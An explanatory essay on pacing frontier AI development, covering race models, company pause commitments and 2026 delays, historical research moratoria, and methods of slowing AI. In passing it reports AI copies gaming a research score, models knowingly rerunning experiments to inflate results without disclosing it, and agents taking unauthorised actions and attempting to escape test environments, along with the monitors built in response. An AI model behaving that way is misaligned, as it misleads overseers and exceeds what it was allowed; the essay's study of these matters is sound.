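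Extra time might not let safety research catch up, partly because safety results are often harder to check than capability results. A new training method succeeds if the model scores higher, but a new alignment method has to work in situations nobody has tried, perhaps on a model that can detect when it is being tested. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration since 2024 is clearest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can use those checks in training. Progress on tasks without such checks may not have sped up as much.

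Suppose AI does its part of the work ten times as fast, and that part is 70% of capabilities research but only 40% of safety research. By the formula above, capabilities research would become 2.7 times as fast and safety research 1.6 times as fast, so safety research would fall further behind despite speeding up.

Early results are promising mainly where success is easy to measure. In July 2025, Anthropic tested an AI agent on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden flaw. A single investigation found the flaw 13% of the time, and combining many investigations raised that to 42%. The researchers already knew what the flaw was, which they would not with an ordinary model.

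Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) studied how to use a weak model to train a stronger one, which stands in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. It scored each method by how much of the performance gap between the weak teacher and the fully trained strong model the method closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in a week. Nine copies of Claude then closed 97% in five days. But the best method brought no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model, and some of the copies looked for ways to cheat on the score.

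Owen and Bye saw similar cheating. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Neither write-up explained this properly, so people had to check everything. A false result in safety research could persuade a company to release a dangerous model, whereas one in capabilities research wastes money and is usually discovered when the next model fails to improve.

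Safety work with clear answers should benefit from AI labour about as much as capabilities research does. Examples are finding ways around a model's safeguards, searching software for security flaws, and measuring how often a monitor catches known attacks. Companies can also give safety more of the AI labour. If Anthropic doubled safety's share of its research compute from the 6% it reported for July, everything else would lose only about 6% of its compute. That would not make the hard-to-check problems easier, but it would delay AI development far less than a long pause would.

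### The cost of waiting

A slowdown also delays benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. The timing matters to him personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

By a rough calculation, a one-year slowdown would save more of the people alive today than it would let die if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population, and the calculation assumes, as an extreme case, that AI would end all these deaths and that the slowdown would postpone this by a full year. If AI would prevent only a third of deaths, the threshold would be 0.25 points.

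A year's slowdown at the frontier would probably delay new treatments by less than a year, because researchers could keep using existing models and new drugs would still have to go through clinical trials. Governments could also make up some of the lost time by speeding up other steps, such as drug review, as the FDA did when it hired more reviewers. But a slowdown that reduces the risk from AI by only a tiny amount could still lead to more deaths than it prevents.

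The economist Charles Jones (2024) compares growth with extinction risk in *The A.I. Dilemma*. In the main example, AI raises living standards by g = 10% a year but brings a δ = 1% risk of extinction each year. People value a year of life at v = 6 times what they consume in a year. If each doubling of consumption is worth the same to them, they should use AI for

T = 1/δ − v/g = 100 − 60 = 40 years

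and then stop. Over that time they would run a risk of about one in three that humanity dies out.

That answer depends on how much people value becoming richer. If the value of extra consumption falls somewhat faster as people get richer, as many economists assume, people in the same model stop after four or five years, at a total risk of about 4%. However, Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also makes them live longer, because they are then risking their lives in exchange for more years of life. The case for speed is therefore stronger for medicine than for economic growth in general.

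Jones treats the yearly risk as fixed, so the model cannot measure the benefit of a slowdown that makes AI safer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers timing in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counting only the interests of people alive now. Under many assumptions, these people would do best if developers reached highly capable AI quickly and then paused briefly before deploying it fully. This result fits the dependence argument, but the strategy requires developers to recognise the right moment and stop. Counting future generations favours more caution, because a few years' delay would harm them little, while extinction would prevent them from ever living.

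## Why companies rarely slow down alone

A company can believe that a slowdown would be worthwhile and still lose by slowing down alone. Its rivals may win over its customers and staff, and most of the danger remains because the rivals keep building. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for government help partly because of this pressure.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the problem with a small mathematical model. Several teams race to build a powerful AI, and only the first one counts. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

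A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. µ measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by skipping them.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it. But its own AI becomes more dangerous, which costs it ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the two effects balance:

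se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

In the model's equilibrium, the teams give up safety, but the most capable team still wins, as it would have if they had all taken full precautions.

The risk also depends on what the teams know. For µ = 2, the model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

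| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no one's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams never makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. If capability matters enough, this outweighs the danger added by more teams. For example, when the importance of capability is µ = 5 and enmity is e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

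Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous because it shows each team how close the race is. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety is

s = Δ/e,

where Δ is its lead over the second team, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader took more precautions than that, the second team would gain by dropping some of its own and overtaking. A narrow lead therefore allows little safety. Even so, sharing information can sometimes help. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 56% when each knows only its own capability and 42% when both know everything.

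The frontier companies seem closest to the last column, since they can test each other's released models and, according to Amodei, the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust and agreeing on common aims. Their warning about information applies to capabilities, not to checking whether rivals take the precautions they promised.

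The model has a single finish line, and no team learns anything before crossing it. Real companies release a series of models and can change course after an accident. Customers, courts and governments could also make carelessness expensive for them.

### When trust would be enough

A made-up example with two companies shows when trust could stop a race. Leading is worth 10 to a company, a tie 5 and trailing 2. The probability of a catastrophe is 20% if both race, 18% if only one does, and 2% if neither does. A catastrophe costs each company L. The expected results for one company are:

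| What the companies do | Formula | L = 20 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 5 − 0.20L | 1 | −15 |
| It races and its rival slows | 10 − 0.18L | 6.4 | −8 |
| It slows and its rival races | 2 − 0.18L | −1.6 | −16 |
| Both slow | 5 − 0.02L | 4.6 | 3 |

At L = 20, a company does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 6.4 instead of 4.6 if its rival slows down, and 1 instead of −1.6 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 4.6 if both slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust does not solve it, because a company that is certain its rival will slow down still does better by racing. An agreement would need a penalty of more than 1.8 for breaking it and a way to detect violations.

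At L = 100, each company prefers to slow down if it expects the other to, and to race if it expects the other to race. Verification could then be enough without any penalty, since a company that can see its rival slowing down has no reason to cheat. Slowing down is the better choice for a company that sees more than a 1 in 12 chance (about 8%) of its rival doing the same. At L = 40, it would need to be about 61% sure.

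Below about 31, a company races whatever it expects its rival to do, and above 150 it slows down whatever its rival does. Between these thresholds, its decision depends on whether it trusts its rival to slow down too.

L includes only what the company itself would lose, which may be far less than the loss to everyone else. The companies may also disagree about the size of L, and one that thinks it is small can keep a more worried one racing. If one thinks L is 20 and the other thinks it is 100, the first will race, and the second, knowing this, will race too.

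The result depends heavily on the assumption that slowing down alone reduces the danger only from 20% to 18%. If it reduced the danger to 10%, a company would slow down even while its rival raced, as long as L was above 30. Much of the argument about whether Anthropic or OpenAI should stop alone is about how much doing so would reduce the danger.

### The race to the top

Amodei's "race to the top" relies on competition to spread good practices, because rivals copy a responsible company to avoid losing people. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that, "almost without fail", those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect, and rivals can adopt published safety techniques directly. In the example above, this kind of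 competition would make racing worth less than 10, because a reckless leader would lose staff and customers.

Embedded evaluators are the best recent example of a company copying a rival's safety practice. OpenAI quickly followed Anthropic in promising to host them. But hosting evaluators takes little time away from development, and it is much harder to get rivals to copy a practice that slows them down.

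The evidence from recruits is also weak because it is mainly Amodei's impressions. Mowshowitz likes the effect but points out that people who want to work at Anthropic have a reason to praise what the company is proud of. Rivals could then overestimate how much a practice matters to candidates.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced a delay to its next model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise may have had little to do with the delay, because there were also rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Customers have rewarded the company too. Its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts after it refused demands from the Pentagon, according to Atlas Daily's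 *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*. But those customers did not have to accept a weaker or later product, whereas in a slowdown they might.

Amodei concedes that a company can also drive a race to the top without leading, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to race for first place. Leading may have a considerable downside. According to ABC News, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of this to help from AI. If rivals try to match that pace, the effect of speeding up may outweigh any care they learn from Anthropic's example, though nobody has measured which effect is larger.

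### Promises to pause

Since 2023, AI companies have published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do when a model has one. Some contain a pause clause, under which the company stops development or deployment if its safeguards are not ready. A company that kept such a promise regardless of its rivals would be slowing down alone.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing, and did not make clear who would decide or who could veto the decision.

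Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without such a limit, nobody can tell when a pause is due. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which would let them all lower their standards together.

These grades measure written promises, and a company may behave better or worse than it promises. The standard is also high for such a young field. But a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so a lack of known methods does not fully explain the low scores. Good practices already existed in the industry but had not spread far, which is a poor result for the race to the top.

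Anthropic, the company with the best score, weakened its pause promise in early 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* attributes this to competitors "blazing ahead". The old policy had allowed Anthropic to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, so the promise was less firm than it sounded. Lawfare quotes the company's argument that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. Anthropic also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

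A company in the middle range of the example would behave this way, slowing down only if others do. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for being in that position. According to Atlas Daily, he thinks the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. California has partly done this with SB 53, which allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A law of this kind also gives companies a reason to promise less or to make vaguer promises.

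### The delays of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless slowed parts of their work several times in 2026:

| Step | Trigger | Length | What continued | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first training pause, summer | Hugging Face attack and signs of dangerous hacking ability | Two weeks | Some other training | OpenAI; outside reviewers studied the attack |
| Anthropic's training pause, summer | Unauthorised actions by its models | Several weeks | Use of released models and safety work | Anthropic; METR was to review the incidents |
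| OpenAI's second training pause, September | Agents exceeding their instructions on government websites | Until OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards | Use of released models | OpenAI and any evaluators it let in |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in alignment tests | About a month until a later version came out | Use of GPT-6 Astra | Anyone could see the missing release, but not the full test results |
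| Anthropic's halt to general releases, autumn | Filters against misuse were not good enough | Until they improve | Use of released models and research | Anyone for the release, evaluators for the filters |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November | A higher safety standard, with no incident | At least six weeks | Other research and use of released models | Embedded evaluators |
| Anthropic's waiting period, announced in November | A trial of its own proposal | 14 days for each model that advances the frontier | Capabilities research with older models | Embedded evaluators |

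OpenAI's first pause is some evidence that safety frameworks matter. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, cites the Hugging Face attack but also preliminary evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra might reach its framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

The summer pauses also led to new safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes OpenAI monitors meant to alert the company's safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams cannot resolve the alert in that time, the activity stops automatically. Anthropic built a system that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, and it cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters.

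Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams temporarily stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its previous work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Such criteria are a better way to end a pause than a fixed date, if the company does not relax them when it gets impatient.

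OpenAI's second pause had a condition of this kind but no published deadline. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents had, for example, taken freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being instructed to. OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

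A few days later OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the decision probably cost it about a month of sales of a better model.

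*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that in the autumn the company paused general releases and limited internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. The internal limits matter more for the pace of research than the pause in releases.

No incident prompted the pretraining delay, which makes it closer to what supporters of pacing want. Anthropic's current models remain available, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, and Amodei may extend the delay if he is disappointed with progress on safety and security. According to Nolan, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. These transfers may do more for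 safety than the six-week delay because they continue after it ends.

Outsiders can see whether a company has released a model but not whether it is training one. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the weeks of its delay on later training stages anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose such a trick. Anthropic's embedded evaluators, who include METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, are better placed to judge, but even they can only estimate what the company would have done without the delay.

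A pause can also hurt a company less than it appears to. In September, OpenAI was so short of compute that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. If a company in that position pauses training, it can use at least some of the freed chips to serve paying customers.

### Whether small steps matter

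In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers Anthropic's 14-day wait almost worthless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before people lose control of AI. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, the total delay would be 6 × 14 = 84 days. He compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down from 90 to 85 km/h when he ought to stop the car.

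The forecast delays are similarly modest. Lifland expects a 14-day wait to delay major milestones by two to four weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) puts the delay to superintelligence at 37 days.

Amodei calls the six-week pretraining delay "very substantial" because the leading companies are so close together. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, so the delay could hurt Anthropic commercially. But it could still do little for safety research, because six weeks is only 6% to 12% of the one or two extra years Amodei wants for alignment.

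The 14-day trial is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes as a legal requirement for everyone. Häggström objects that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. He supports a position called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), as do Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against it. If a leading company gave up its business because it thought AI too dangerous, governments might take the danger more seriously. This effect, which the two-company example leaves out, could matter more than the small direct reduction in risk.

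Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic with rough numbers. If the company thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60% when someone else does, stopping alone would double the risk of a bad outcome from 20% to 40%. However, every leading company can make this argument. They cannot all be the safest, and each has a financial interest in believing it is.

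A better defence of the waiting period is that it tests how a longer one would work. Lifland wants a far longer slowdown, but he welcomes the 14 days partly as practice. Anthropic will have to decide which new models count as advancing the frontier, keep them out of capabilities research while letting staff use them for other work, and find out whether its evaluators would notice a violation. A 90-day rule would raise the same problems, so it makes sense to find them in a short trial. Other companies will learn from it only if Anthropic publishes what went wrong.

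The trial cannot show whether Anthropic would accept the losses from a much longer wait, or whether its rivals would follow. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer's pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". At a staff meeting in September, according to Siddiqui, Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies, though agreement among them may be hard to reach.

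## Earlier moratoria on research and weapons testing

Rivals have sometimes stopped dangerous work together. The nuclear powers suspended their tests in 1958, and molecular biologists put off certain genetic experiments in 1974. Influenza researchers paused some of their experiments in 2012, and the US government stopped funding similar work in 2014. The molecular biologists acted before anyone had been hurt, whereas the safety rules for cars and medicines came after many deaths.

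### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the worry about it to 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist warned that this could spread a cancer-causing gene, and Mertz gave up the experiment. Two years later, other Californian scientists got bacteria to copy DNA from a frog, which suggested that almost any gene could cross between species.

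In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment until the hazards were better understood or could be contained. The first would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. They urged care with other animal DNA but did not ask anyone to stop using it. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, two leaders of the field who had much to lose from a halt.

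The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium "universally observed", but nobody inspected laboratories, so that judgement relies on scientists having been open with one another.

The halt lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, from lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench to airlocks and compulsory showers. It still advised against a few experiments, such as cloning toxin genes. The participants' most useful idea was to work with bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Later US rules required one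 grade of these bacteria to be so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. By then the voluntary agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists", according to *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* by Fredrickson, who was the agency's director at the time. The guidelines bound only researchers with NIH money, but the agency funded most of the field. Other federal agencies adopted them, and most companies followed them voluntarily. Congress considered a dozen bills on the subject in 1977 and 1978 and passed none. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that scientific advisers in Europe let each country choose between the American and British guidelines.

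Fredrickson writes that the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely the usual laboratory strain, K-12, was to cause an epidemic. But public hearings, legal requirements and disputes over procedure kept the rules almost unchanged until January 1979, after which the NIH relaxed them quickly. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reports that about 80% of studies used K-12, and that the agency exempted research with this strain in July 1981. Consulting more infection experts earlier could therefore have avoided some of the strictest years.

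Commercial interest strained the agreement. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. In early 1977, a San Francisco researcher racing to clone the insulin gene used a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the researcher's laboratory kept working with the results for a time after discovering the breach, but eventually destroyed them. Genentech legally avoided the strictest rules by building a human insulin gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells. It produced insulin in bacteria in 1978, and Yi argues that the company might not have won the race without the restrictions.

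In hindsight, the feared microbes were unlikely. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) calls the fears "greatly overstated" but still considers the episode a success, because the field went on to produce insulin, vaccines and much else. According to the National Library of Medicine, the moratorium slowed progress only briefly. That is plausible for the seven months it lasted, but the NIH guidelines restricted some experiments for years. The guidelines have also lasted much longer than the fears. NIH did not propose replacing them until August 2026, when its *Request for Comment* (2026) outlined a policy that would cover all biohazards and reduce bureaucracy for low-risk work.

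### Gain-of-function research on viruses

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, often to find out how a natural virus might evolve. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States made viruses that carried a key protein from H5N1 bird flu and could spread between ferrets. Critics feared that there could be an accident or that terrorists could copy the methods.

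On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that the pause covered experiments likely to make highly pathogenic H5N1 spread more easily in mammals, and any experiments with live viruses already known to spread between ferrets. Other research on H5N1 continued. Fouchier acknowledged that the organisers worried governments might otherwise stop the work.

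The pause lasted just over a year, six times as long as planned. In February 2012, a meeting at the World Health Organization recommended continuing it until the authorities had settled the safety conditions. The Dutch government's advisers judged the existing laboratory precautions adequate, while Canada demanded the highest level of containment. In October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that it was unreasonable to wait until every country had decided. The researchers declared the pause over in January 2013, while the United States was still working on its rules.

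The researchers had used much of the moratorium to explain the benefits of their work, and people who wanted to resume the experiments decided when the conditions for doing so were met. CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) quotes the molecular biologist Richard Ebright, who called the restart "premature and irresponsible" because nobody had done an independent assessment of risks and benefits. An editorial in *Nature* agreed that such an assessment was missing, but said the pause had improved scrutiny of the claimed benefits.

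In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government imposed a funding pause instead of leaving the decision to researchers. It stopped new funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air (U.S. Government, 2014). Agencies could make exceptions for urgent public health or security needs. The government asked, but did not require, privately funded researchers to pause too.

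The government could check compliance through its grants, but it was hard to decide which experiments the pause covered. The NIH at first identified 18 projects that might be affected and then had to discuss individual experiments with the scientists. The U.S. Government (2014) explained that it had stopped the relevant work under existing contracts but had asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily.

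Officials planned to finish their review in less than a year but took more than three. Their advisers commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits, the kind of study that critics had said was missing in 2013. Meanwhile, Kawaoka's laboratory used a system without live virus to look for mutations that help bird flu viruses multiply in mammalian cells. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced eight criteria for funding. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby regrets that nobody tested the new review process first.

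Nobody can say how much safer the pause made the world. Pandemics that start in laboratories are rare, so three years would probably have passed without one even if the experiments had continued. It is equally uncertain what the stopped experiments would have discovered.

In 2025 the NIH again suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, and a July 2026 policy prohibits federal support for it, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear the policy's vague wording will make it harder to tell what is allowed.

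### Nuclear tests

In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test made the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. The Soviet Union announced a suspension in March 1958, just after completing a series of tests, but the United States and Britain kept testing. In August, President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva. Britain made the same offer. All three countries hurried to test before the talks, and the Soviet Union tested twice more in early November. After that, none of the three tested a nuclear weapon for almost three years.

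This moratorium consisted of separate declarations, without a treaty or inspectors. It stopped nuclear test explosions but not the design or production of weapons. Some safety research also continued during the halt. American scientists secretly ran a few dozen experiments with tiny nuclear yields, mainly to check that a bomb would not go off in an accident.

Each side watched the other with seismometers and with aircraft that collected radioactive dust. Nobody could hide a large explosion in the atmosphere, but a small one underground could look like an earthquake. In 1958, experts from both sides proposed a network of about 180 monitoring posts. New American data soon suggested that the experts had underestimated how hard it was to tell explosions from earthquakes, and the United States started a large research programme on the problem.

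France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. Eisenhower had already declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice. The Soviet Union ended the moratorium on 1 September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, two days after announcing that it would, and the United States resumed testing within two weeks. The Soviet Union must have started preparing well before September, because it carried out dozens of tests that autumn, including the largest nuclear explosion in history.

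The three powers conducted 116 tests in 1958 and 177 in 1962. Tension over Berlin and Cuba explains some of the increase, but weapons designers had also spent nearly three years accumulating ideas they could not test. Critics of AI pauses fear a similar overhang.

In August 1963, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted at least seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, even though France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward. It did little to slow weapons development, because the United States and the Soviet Union moved their testing underground, where they conducted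 about two-thirds of all their tests.

### Which conditions frontier AI meets

Five conditions help to explain why these halts held or failed:

| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Virus research, 2012–17 | Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors | A small research field | A few dozen researchers and a few funders | Three states, with France outside | A few leading companies, mostly in two countries |
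| Low commercial stakes | Yes, at first | Yes | Yes, but the military stakes were huge | No, and the military stakes are also high |
| Visible violations | Only through scientists' openness | Partly, through grants and publications | Yes, except for small underground tests | For releases, but seldom for training or research |
| Good substitutes | Weakened bacteria, later synthetic genes | Work without live virus, for some questions | Laboratory work, later underground tests | Existing models and smaller experiments |
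| A clear line | Fairly clear | Disputed | Clear | Clear for training compute, unclear for capabilities research |

Frontier AI clearly meets only the first condition, having few actors, and the nuclear case suggests that this is not enough. The testing moratorium involved only three governments, yet it collapsed when one of them decided it had more to gain from testing.

An AI slowdown compares least favorably with earlier moratoria on commercial stakes. Biologists in 1974 gave up publications and perhaps a Nobel Prize, whereas AI companies would give up revenue they need to pay for tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips. Money can weaken a safety norm quickly. In the insulin race, the San Francisco breach happened less than three years after the Berg letter. The NIH could at least threaten to withhold grants, but no single funder has that kind of power over the frontier AI companies.

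A halt is easier to accept when a substitute for the halted work is available, but the substitute can also defeat the halt's purpose. Using weakened bacteria made recombinant DNA research safer. Underground nuclear testing, which the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty allowed, protected people from fallout but let the arms race continue. If AI companies limited only large training runs, small experiments would be the substitute. A limit on all capabilities research would probably lead to arguments over individual projects, as the 2014 US pause in funding for gain-of-function research did.

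The two pauses on virus research also show how hard it is to plan the end of a pause. Both ran far over schedule, largely because government reviews took longer than expected. AI companies would therefore have reason to doubt a promise that a government-run pause will last only six months. An automatic end date would reassure them, but it might arrive before the safety work is finished.

### How much the precedents prove

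A sceptic can fairly object that these halts were narrow, short or inexpensive. The Berg letter covered two kinds of experiment in a young field, and in the DNA Learning Center's *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*, Berg stresses that the signatories did not consider every conceivable experiment dangerous. The influenza pause covered one type of research on one virus, and the funding pause initially concerned 18 projects. None of these halts deprived customers of a product they were already using. A year without new frontier models would cost AI companies far more, so the biologists' restraint is weak evidence of how those companies would respond.

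The nuclear moratorium is the best answer to that objection. Each government believed its survival might depend on its weapons, yet each stopped testing for almost three years. However, large explosions were easy to detect, and the governments could keep the weapons they had already built.

Supporters of restraint also point out that successes are easy to overlook, because a technology nobody develops leaves little trace. Historians know about Mertz's abandoned experiment mainly because it led to a famous conference. Other scientists have presumably dropped dangerous projects without anyone writing about it. Imperiale and Casadevall note that no state has been documented attacking another with a biological agent since the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, although the treaty has no verification system.

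But broken promises can also stay hidden, as when the Soviet Union signed that convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years. Companies and governments also drop many technologies because they are useless or too expensive, which can look like restraint. The historical record therefore probably understates how often people hold back, but by an unknown amount. The bias should be smaller for technologies that already have many paying customers, because those customers would notice if the product stopped improving.

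## Methods of slowing AI development and the delay each would buy

People who want to slow frontier AI have proposed five main methods. A company could wait before letting a new model help build others, limit the compute it spends on capabilities research, delay a pretraining run, stop pretraining at an agreed level, or first convince auditors that each advance is safe. Where estimates exist, the delays range from a few days to about a year.

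### What a slowdown can reduce

AI progress depends on four inputs: training compute for the large runs that produce new models, experiment compute for the many smaller runs that test ideas, the human labour of researchers and engineers, and the labour of AI agents that write code, run experiments and prepare data. Larsen and Dean (2026) point out in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a slowdown has to reduce at least one of these inputs or make companies use them less efficiently. A company would use them less efficiently if, for example, it gave up forms of AI reasoning that people cannot read.

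| Method | Rule | What it mainly reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | A new model may not help with capabilities research for a fixed time | AI labour |
| Compute cap | Capabilities research may use only a set share or amount of compute | Training compute, experiment compute and AI labour, since agents run on the same chips |
| Delayed pretraining run | A large training run starts later | Training compute, temporarily |
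| Perplexity limit | Nobody pretrains a model that predicts text better than an agreed level | The benefit of more training compute |
| Safety case | The company needs approval for each advance | All four inputs, if the auditors refuse |

None of these methods directly limits human labour. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written a week after the employees' letter of July 2026, lists human researchers as a possible target but recommends other targets.

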